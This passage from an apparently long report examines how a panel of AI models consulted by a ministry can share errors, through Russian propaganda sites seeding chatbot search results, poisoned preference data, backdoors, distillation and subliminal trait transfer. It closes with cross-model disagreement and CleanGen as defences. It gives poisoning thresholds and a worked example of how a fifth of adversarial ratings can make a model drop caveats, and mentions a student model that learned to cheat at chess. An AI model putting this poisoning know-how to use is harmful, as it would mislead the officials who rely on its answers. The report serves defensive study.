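- It stated the capture as fact and added that there was no recent sign of Ukraine retaking the village.

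If the minister's staff ask each model only once, they cannot tell whether a difference between answers comes from the models or from ordinary variation between runs of the same model. Asking several times takes little effort, and if one model's answers conflict, the staff have a reason to phone the district even if they have no second model. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model can be consistent simply because every search returns the same planted pages. Alyukov and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a claim in only 3–4% of repeated answers, and Gemini in 17%.

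Checking whether the models had cited different pages would not have helped much either. Claude read pages from TASS, RT and Sputnik, the main Russian state outlets. The researchers never saw Mistral read them, so it must have found the defence ministry's claim elsewhere. Two lists of links with little in common can therefore lead back to one press statement. Claude's remark about where the reports came from would have been more useful to the minister than any comparison of verdicts.

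The Index also tested whether blocking known propaganda sites would help. When a list of 191 sites was not blocked, at least one of them appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 answers. When the sites were blocked, this happened for only one answer. But 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, though the result is what one would expect if other sites carry the same claims.

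### The Pravda network and the larger audits

The Pravda network is built to spread a claim across many sites. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), it began in April 2022, grew to about 150 web domains aimed at 49 countries, and published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, translated into dozens of languages. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* gives later figures of 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025.

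Few people read the Pravda network's sites. Its main English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, which is one reason NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, thinks the intended audience is software. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that the operators use search engine optimisation to make their pages rank higher in search results. Blocking the network's domains would leave other routes into AI models open. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to each other's posts.

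NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48% and did neither in 18%. Seven of the ten linked to the network's articles.

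NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot, but two of its examples show how many repeated the same falsehood. Six of the ten repeated a claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, and four repeated a claim that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. If a ministry had picked a panel of three from the ten at random, there would have been a 67% chance that a majority repeated the first claim and a 17% chance that all three did. For the second claim, the chances would have been 33% and 3%. NewsGuard's question about the first claim was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", so some of the failures may have come from the false premise and not from anything the chatbots found online.

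A later round, in August 2025, produced figures for each chatbot. The Decoder reports that the share of false claims repeated was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 37% for both Copilot and Mistral, 40% for both ChatGPT and Meta's assistant, 47% for the search assistant Perplexity, and 57% for a chatbot from the company Inflection. Although Claude had the lowest rate, it was among the chatbots from six developers that repeated one fabricated claim as fact, according to Euronews (2025).

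Web search seems to have contributed to these failures. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after most had adopted live search. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. When one model in a panel replies that it has no information about the village, the minister has a reason for caution. The panel loses that warning if the model instead finds three planted pages and gives the same answer as the others.

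Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on material from one Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine) presents the test as a case study in how states could exploit the marketing techniques that companies use to get their products into chatbots' answers. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers drew 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked the models about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

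In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate side of a debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the claims without saying that the source was under sanctions, and in 52% they rejected or refuted the claims. All five models, from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, cited the foundation favourably at least once. Some of the models tested differed from those a ministry would use today. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini, the model tested, had since been retired and had only been available to software developers. Mistral said that a raw model lacks some of the processing in its finished product.

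The foundation's claims reached the models through many sites. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts 437 different links across a set of sites that supported one another, which made one source look like many. If the minister's office instructed its models to report only what two websites confirm, the adversary could defeat this sensible precaution by using two websites.

### Planted stories or missing coverage

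Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat such claims. NewsGuard blames "LLM grooming", the mass publication of falsehoods to get them into training data or search results. Alyukov and colleagues think gaps in reliable coverage explain most of it. In their test, only 5% of answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a site in the Pravda network, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. All 34 links appeared in answers about obscure details, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers about widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had corrupted the models themselves, its sites would have turned up for broad questions too.

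They also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used some designed to bypass safety filters, and did not separate claims a chatbot endorsed from claims it flagged. The last objection is partly right, because NewsGuard counts a false claim repeated "only with a caveat urging caution" as misinformation. This probably explains some of the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and Alyukov's 5%. If a ministry's officials read the whole answer, a caveat may be enough to protect them, but if a program reduces each answer to yes or no, NewsGuard's stricter count is the safer guide.

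The evidence from obscure questions is harder to interpret than Alyukov and colleagues suggest. An adversary who filled gaps on purpose would produce the same pattern, because planted pages rank highly only where they have little competition. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, since the Pravda network translates whatever its sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a good argument that the network does not target gaps, but it doesn't show that the operators have no interest in chatbots, because a publisher who floods every subject will fill the gaps without needing to know where they are.

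An adversary can also create a gap in coverage by inventing an event. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), which appeared before Alyukov's study, described Russia, China and Iran as exploiting missing coverage, and the Global Disinformation Index gives invented events as an example. No mainstream outlet covered the supposed capture of Volnoye because it had not happened. Whoever invents an event is the first to write about it and may be the only one for a few hours or days.

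There is little direct evidence of what the operators intended. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's pages that Demos checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, but any publisher who wants visitors from search engines has a reason to let crawlers in. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that models play along with leading questions on invented stories about one time in six, but says this doesn't prove anyone rigged the websites for AI. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the American Sunlight Project, which proposed the idea of LLM grooming, lists the Institute for Strategic Dialogue among those who have documented it. But Maristany de las Casas, writing for that institute, found only two Pravda links in 300 answers and concluded that outsiders lack the data to tell whether grooming happens on a large scale.

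Either explanation leaves the minister's panel vulnerable, since a gap in coverage affects every model that searches the web. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. Developers can block a network that targets their models, although The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still give users content from Russian outlets banned in the EU. If the problem is missing coverage, someone has to publish accurate information for search engines to find. A government could do some of this itself, for example by posting a dated list of the villages it still holds, though listing some villages might help the enemy.

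### The same question in another language

A subject can have plenty of reliable coverage in one language and almost none in another. Pplware reports that France 24 repeated a test by Nordic journalists, asking Copilot about a false rumour that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Copilot rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Chine Labbé, who heads NewsGuard's European work, says chatbots resist falsehoods better in widely spoken languages and do much worse where propaganda is common and there are few fact-checkers.

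Maristany de las Casas found little difference between languages, but he tested only widely spoken ones. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 9 of 60 answers in German and in French, and in 12 of 60 in Spanish and in Italian. Similar sources came up in all five languages. ChatGPT's answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German included an English article from RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani website. A single page can therefore reach ministries in several countries without being translated.

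A government that works in a small language can expose bad search results, as well as slanted training text, by asking again in English. If three assistants agree in Finnish but their English answers contradict the Finnish ones, the Finnish search results may be the problem. The France 24 test covered only Copilot, so it does not show how often other assistants would make the same mistake.

Differences between languages can also come from a model's training, including state media in its training data, or from rules its developer imposed. Centrum.cz reports a test of six chatbots on seven questions about Russia's war. The Chinese model DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian, but two of its seven Russian answers (29%) used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation" for the invasion. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian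 answers and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. The ministry could separate these causes from the effect of search results by giving a model the same documents each time and changing only the language of the question. If the difference disappears, the search results probably caused it.

### How often this would happen to a ministry

Auditors choose claims they know to be false and subjects on which a model is likely to fail, so their percentages don't estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Pplware reports that NewsGuard also tested chatbots that month on five claims from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated them half the time. When journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots,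 only two answers cited the network, according to Centrum.cz. The wording of a question also affects the result. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

The American Sunlight Project has tried to estimate how many Russian-influenced answers chatbot users actually receive, and arrived at no fewer than 500,000 a month. It started from survey figures on how many people in each EU country use chatbots for news, used Google searches to estimate how much of that use concerned Ukraine, and then applied the share of Ukraine-related answers that Russian sources have influenced. The result is uncertain because people may ask chatbots about different things than they search for on Google, and because the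 share of influenced answers can more than double with the wording of the question.

Even a reliable average for the public would be a poor guide for the minister. Most people who ask about the war want to know about peace talks or a major battle, which are widely reported. Her staff ask about particular villages, units and supply roads, often within hours of an event, and an adversary has more to gain from misleading them than from misleading a casual reader. Their questions are closer to the ones auditors choose. To estimate its own risk, the ministry could test its models on questions its staff have asked in recent months, add some about events that hostile sites reported but that never happened, and record which models accepted each claim.

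## Shared labelling vendors, preference data and model-generated training data

Three models that learned from different web pages and use different search engines may still have gone through much the same post-training. Developers hire the same contractors, download the same public datasets, follow each other's published methods and train new models on existing models' answers. All three models could therefore repeat enemy communiqués to the minister without a caveat, whichever village she asks about.

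### From ratings to behaviour

During post-training, a reward model learns to predict raters' preferences. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)). The reward model then scores the main model's answers to many new prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight *β* limits how far the main model moves from its starting point.

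A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that DPO derives from the same goal of a high reward with a penalty for moving too far. At its optimum, either kind of training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*).

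This can turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Suppose a model is equally likely to report a communiqué with or without a caveat, and honest raters are evenly split. An adversary controls a fifth of the ratings on this subject and always chooses the version without the caveat. That version then wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of the comparisons, and the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of omitting the caveat rise from even to about 58 to 1, so the model omits it 98% of the time. If communiqués come up in 1% of all comparisons, the adversary needs to control only 0.2% of the dataset.

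Real training stops short of the optimum. The attack also depends on honest raters being divided. If 70% of them preferred the caveat, the version without it would win only 44% of the comparisons, and the model would omit the caveat about 8% of the time.

Ratings also affect answers to questions that no rater has seen, because the reward model scores those answers too. An early experiment, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), tried to plant a trigger that would make models with 7 and 13 billion parameters produce harmful answers on any topic. Poisoned demonstrations alone did not make the trigger work on unfamiliar topics, but poisoned ratings did once they made up at least 5% of the data.

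Demonstrations can also have unexpectedly wide effects. Feng and colleagues cite a model that learned to write insecure code and then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that began to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century after researchers trained it on a list of bird names without noticing that the names were archaic.

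### Contractors that serve rival developers

Labelling vendors recruit people to write and compare answers, and sell the results to AI developers. *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Scale AI's customers in 2025 included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024. OpenAI had decided to pull back several months before news broke that Meta was taking a 49% stake in Scale. The other three moved to leave or cut back after the news, because Meta's competitors feared that it would learn their research plans. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Surge AI gained several of Scale's former customers, including OpenAI and Google, so those two ended up sharing a supplier again.

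A third vendor, Mercor, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) adds Google DeepMind and two newer laboratories, and reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from foundation model developers. Mercor also plans to seek customers among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it succeeds, the same contractor could have supplied ratings for both models at a ministry that chose one American and one Chinese model for independence.

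An adversary who takes a job as a rater would probably work on one customer's project at a time, but someone able to edit the vendor's database could alter the data that several customers receive. Even then, the vendor's share of each developer's data limits the damage. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reports that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's needs. A vendor that supplies 5% of a developer's ratings would have to corrupt all of them to reach the threshold in the 2023 experiment. An attack on one narrow subject, such as communiqués, would require far fewer corrupted ratings.

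Mercor suffered a serious breach in March 2026. Nolan reports that the hacking group TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to AI services. The infected versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. OpenAI kept working with Mercor but investigated whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's training data.

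These reports describe data being stolen, not altered, and an intruder who can copy a database cannot necessarily change it. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that it is unclear how much of the experts' work was taken, though the stolen material was allegedly on sale for $1 million. The theft could still help a later attack, since a buyer might learn what raters are instructed to reward. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the breach also exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots. An adversary could use those to impersonate or blackmail a rater.

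There appears to be no documented case of one vendor's data being used to manipulate models from several developers. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because altered ratings look like ordinary differences of opinion, and neither vendors nor developers publish the ratings.

### Public datasets of ratings and instructions

Developers with less money can download ratings and demonstrations instead of buying them. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a well-known set of comparisons, and Stanford researchers built another, SHP, from votes on Reddit. Alpaca, also from Stanford, contains instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Unrelated organisations can therefore train open models on the same examples, and an attacker who altered a popular copy of a dataset would reach everyone who later downloaded it.

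Most experiments on poisoned preferences use such public data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) poisoned 4.6% of the comparisons in a version of HH-RLHF, about 2,000 pairs, and 1% of those in SHP. It used a language model to write poisoned answers that resembled the genuine preferred answers in length, style and content, and found them too similar for software that looks for unusual entries to filter out easily.

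*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) compared several ways of choosing which examples to alter. When the researchers chose at random, they had to poison 4–5% of the data to plant a backdoor, whether or not training used a separate reward model. With DPO, which doesn't use one, choosing the most influential examples reduced this to 0.5%. Making a model generally harmful without a trigger could take as much as 25% of the data.

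The 0.5% figure may be too low for an attack on several developers at once, because the most influential examples vary with the model's architecture. An attacker who poisons one public dataset can't tailor it to every model trained on it, so the 4–5% figure for random selection may be the better guide. The 25% figure is for making a model behave harmfully in general. Slanting a model on one subject could require a much lower percentage, as the communiqué example suggests, but these experiments did not test that.

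The older studies used models from 2023 and 2024. More recently, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and trained a Pythia model and a Qwen model on the dataset with DPO. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which the model preferred the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. The effect on new prompts was much more limited, so a model can learn nearly all the planted preferences without applying them widely. Both models also scored higher on a helpfulness benchmark after training, the Qwen model by 18.3 percentage points, so two developers who tested the dataset this way would both have had a reason to adopt it.

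Clean data at a later training stage can undo some of the damage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the demonstrations planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise. Later training on clean preference data deactivated it. If the minister's three developers all used the same poisoned demonstrations but collected their own preference data, one or more of the models might recover. If they also shared the preference data, an adversary could try to poison both stages.

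A large dataset may also protect developers more when they train on human feedback than in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size that Souly and colleagues tested. The 2023 experiment suggested that for human feedback, the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that the number needed was also nearly constant in fine-tuning on demonstrations, so a large dataset may offer less protection there.

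### Published recipes and AI judges

Some developers publish their whole post-training recipe, including the datasets, the order of the stages and the training settings. If one of those datasets is poisoned, a company that follows the recipe trains on it too. Many recipes use an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of human raters. If three developers use the same judge, its preferences can influence all three models, even if the models share no training text. Goel and colleagues, whose similarity measure is described earlier, also found that AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them.

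A judge can pass on a preference even if it only chooses among existing examples. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with an ordinary preference dataset and a model that has received a hidden instruction. For each pair, let *p* be the prompt, *A* the preferred answer, *B* the rejected one and *s* the instruction. The method computes

*w* = [ln P(*A* | *p*, *s*) − ln P(*B* | *p*, *s*)] − [ln P(*A* | *p*) − ln P(*B* | *p*)]

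and keeps only the pairs with the highest *w*. If the instruction is to trust the enemy's defence ministry, and it changes the model's odds for *A* over *B* from 2 to 1 to 6 to 1, then *w* is ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1. A student trained on the selected pairs can acquire the preference although nobody added or rewrote an answer. The preference can also pass between different model families, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.

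An adversary who could change the standing instructions of a judge that several developers share might use this effect to influence their models at once. No experiment described here did this with commercial models. Developers seldom disclose which judges they use, so a ministry would have to ask them.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's mistakes and habits along with its skills. If the teacher repeats communiqués without a caveat, the student can learn to do the same. An adversary who corrupted one widely used teacher could influence models whose developers had never used the poisoned source.

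Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, but it also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that developers apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being about the boundary between theft and standard industry practice.

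The minister has a different reason to care whether the accusation is true. She might have put Claude and a DeepSeek model on the same panel because their developers are rivals in different countries. If one model was trained on the other's answers, the two may share errors that neither company's public statements would reveal. But the 16 million exchanges are a total for all three accused companies, and that figure doesn't show how much of the text was used to train any particular model or which subjects it covered. The subjects matter because a model would learn little about villages from even millions of conversations about programming.

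### Hidden traits and shared ancestry

A teacher model can also pass on traits that its answers do not visibly contain. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher to love a certain animal and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers often came to prefer the same animal. The effect appeared with several OpenAI models and an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

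In that first study, the preference passed only between models that shared a base, the pretrained model they both started from. It did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for instance. Tang and colleagues tested this limit with small open models, many with only 160 million parameters. They trained students under many settings and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control model did.

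| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

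Chance alone would rarely have produced more than about 4% in any row. A shared base is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually small. The effect can also be much stronger in one direction than the other, because some models pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly. Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers in the Pythia experiments with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained. A filter that looks for mentions of an animal or a village would not flag such data.

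The original experiments transferred simple preferences, but more harmful traits can be transferred the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess, and its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. These contain more information than the finished text, which is usually all that someone copying answers from a chat service gets.

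How a developer trains the student also affects how strongly it picks up the teacher's traits. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all of the student's parameters, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, it did so 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concludes that the effect comes from LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that other ways of limiting changes to the student also strengthened it, as did more data, and Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA. Developers often use LoRA to save money, so a training recipe that includes it could make many developers' models more vulnerable to the same hidden trait.

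These results make it important for the minister's panel to know which base each model came from. Models adapted from one published base, including national models built on a foreign one, could pass hidden traits to each other through data that looks harmless. Hidden traits pass less easily between models with unrelated bases, but opinions expressed in the text can still get through. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answered ordinary questions and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned its favourite subject, but the preference still reached students from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and that human readers and AI judges could often identify these traces. Careful inspection can therefore help against the kind of transfer most relevant to a panel of unrelated models.

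### Keeping only what several suppliers' data agree on

A ministry that trains its own model can treat its suppliers as a panel. Suppose it buys demonstrations from three vendors, and one vendor's data would raise from 10% to 80% the probability that the model repeats a communiqué without a caveat. Mixing the three datasets would dilute the slant but might not remove it. If the ministry instead trained a separate model on each dataset and averaged their predictions, the probability would be (80% + 10% + 10%) / 3, or about 33%.

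Narang and colleagues propose a stricter rule. They also train one model per dataset, all from the same base, and then compare each model's next-word probabilities with the base model's. If every dataset moved a probability in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise it uses the base model's value, which is 10% in this example. They use the combined predictions to generate new answers to the training prompts, then train a fresh copy of the base model on those answers.

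In one test, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also carried a hidden preference for a different animal. The final model ended 86% of its answers with a joke, while its preferences for the two animals were only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's in total. In another test, the method held bad medical advice to 2.5–5% of answers even when three of the four models had learned from bad advice. Requiring only three of the four to agree gave 36 bad answers out of 80 (45%).

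*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that a model trained this way can still learn a hidden trait from any individual dataset, but does not express it when only a minority of the datasets carry it. Narang and colleagues add that agreement does not make an answer correct, and that one adversary posing as several suppliers could create false agreement. They have not tested the method against attackers who know the rule and adapt their data to it. A ministry that uses the method would therefore need to check whether its vendors employ the same raters or buy from the same subcontractor.

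## Disagreement between models as a warning of tampering

A ministry that buys finished models can't choose what they learned, but it can compare their answers. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software project in which developers used a language model to translate code and accepted one wrong translation. They discovered the error only when they tried a second model to save money and its version of that code behaved differently. The paper argues that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data. A disagreement is still a strong reason to check the answers, though both may turn out to be acceptable.

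To use disagreement as a warning, the minister's staff have to decide what counts as disagreement and find out how often it occurs when nobody has interfered.

### Comparing answers by meaning

A program that compares only words will find a difference between "the village has fallen" and "enemy troops now hold it". Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare meanings instead. Their program scores how similar two answers are in meaning, and from these scores it calculates three quantities:

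- *Self-disagreement* is 1 minus the average similarity among one model's own repeated answers.
- *Total disagreement* is 1 minus the average similarity between that model's answers and those of the other models.
- *Cross-model disagreement* is total disagreement minus self-disagreement.

If the minister's first model says the village has fallen every time it is asked, its answers might have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.55 to the other models' answers. Its total disagreement is then 0.45, of which 0.05 is self-disagreement, leaving 0.40 as cross-model disagreement. Repeatedly asking this model alone would have revealed only the 0.05.

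Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with five open models from different developers, each with 7–9 billion parameters. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so it is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

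Total disagreement had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task, with both methods using ten answers per question. The largest gain, 0.15, came on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers. With larger commercial models on short factual questions, using total disagreement instead of self-disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

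These gains are modest in practice. If the models declined to answer the most doubtful fifth of the multi-document questions, their accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with total disagreement as the measure of doubt and 66.2% with self-disagreement.

Cross-model disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models usually got the same questions right, because an unusual answer was then probably wrong. On tasks where each model succeeded on different questions, a correct answer often differed from the others' wrong ones. A panel of specialists, each strong on a different subject, would therefore set off more false alarms than a panel of generalists. The method also did poorly on summaries, because there are many correct ways to write one. It is better suited to factual questions, such as who holds a village, than to requests for advice, such as whether to withdraw.

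### Comparing claims and sources

Comparing whole answers can hide a disagreement on the point that matters most. Two long briefings may agree about the weather, the roads and the neighbouring villages, and differ only on whether the village has fallen. The staff can avoid this by splitting each answer into separate claims and recording whether each model affirms, denies or omits each claim.

| Claim | First model | Second model | Third model |
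|---|---|---|---|
| The village has fallen | States it as fact, citing a regional news site | Attributes it to the enemy's defence ministry | Finds no evidence |
| The bridge is intact | States it as fact, citing a satellite analyst | States it as fact, citing the same analyst | Does not mention it |

The table records the second model's attribution, which a yes-or-no comparison would omit. It also distinguishes a model that found no evidence from one that did not address the subject, since an omission does not count as disagreement.

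The staff need to check the sources even when the models agree. The first two models' agreement about the bridge adds little, because it rests on one analyst's work. As the answers about Volnoye showed, different links can also lead back to a single press statement, so the staff have to follow each citation to the earliest report. If every model's claim comes from one unconfirmed report, the staff have reason to telephone the district even though nothing has set off the alarm. Splitting answers by hand takes time, and a language model may drop the caveats that make the comparison useful.

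### Scoring one model's answer with another's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so a second model can score the first one's answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, published in March, call this score cross-model perplexity. The second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. If the answer has *T* tokens and the verifier gives token *t* the probability *p*ₜ, the score is

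CMP = exp[−(1/*T*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*T*)]

The score equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.02 and 0.9, and the third token is the word "fallen". The product is 0.013, so the score is (1/0.013)^(1/4), or about 3.0. If the verifier had given "fallen" a probability of 0.7, the score would have been about 1.2. A high score means that the verifier would have been unlikely to write the answer.

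Gorbett and Jana used seven open models from five families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They paired an answering model with a verifying model and asked up to 2,000 questions per test. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), arithmetic word problems, and trivia questions with and without a supporting passage. For comparison, they measured the answering model's own uncertainty, meaning how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

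| Test | Model's own uncertainty | Cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Trivia without a passage | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trivia with a passage | 0.73 | 0.66 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity did better for 12 of the 15 pairs. The best result, 0.90, came from two models of about the same size, and a larger difference in accuracy between the two models did not improve the score. On trivia questions with a passage, a more accurate verifier did help. Pairing Mistral and Qwen, which had almost equal accuracy, gave an AUROC of 0.42 on that test, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge, since a verifier that would make the same mistake gives it a high probability.

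The trivia test with a passage most resembles a model reading search results, and it is also where cross-model perplexity did worst relative to the model's own uncertainty. The ministry would also have trouble checking answers about last night's news, because a verifier that reads the same planted page will probably give the false answer a high probability, and one that reads no pages may give a low probability to any claim about a recent event, true or false.

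Having the second model answer the question and checking whether the answers matched worked as well as cross-model perplexity or better. For pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, comparing answers scored 0.76 on MMLU, against 0.75 for cross-model perplexity, and 0.90 on arithmetic, against 0.62. It also scored higher on both trivia tests. However, it takes more computing because the second model has to write an answer, which matters to a company that serves millions of users but hardly to a ministry that asks a few hundred questions a day.

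None of these experiments involved tampering. Both studies measured how well disagreement detects accidental errors, and Gorbett and Jana's study covered only small open models, so the results don't show how often disagreement would detect a planted falsehood.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Some methods look for backdoors directly. CleanGen, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, developed to block backdoored text as a model writes it, compares the model with a second one, the reference, token by token. For each token, it calculates

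*s* = *P*(token, suspect model) / *P*(token, reference model)

If *s* is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. Suppose a trigger makes the suspect model give "fallen" a probability of 0.9, while the reference model gives it 0.03. Then *s* is 0.9/0.03 = 30, so CleanGen replaces the word.

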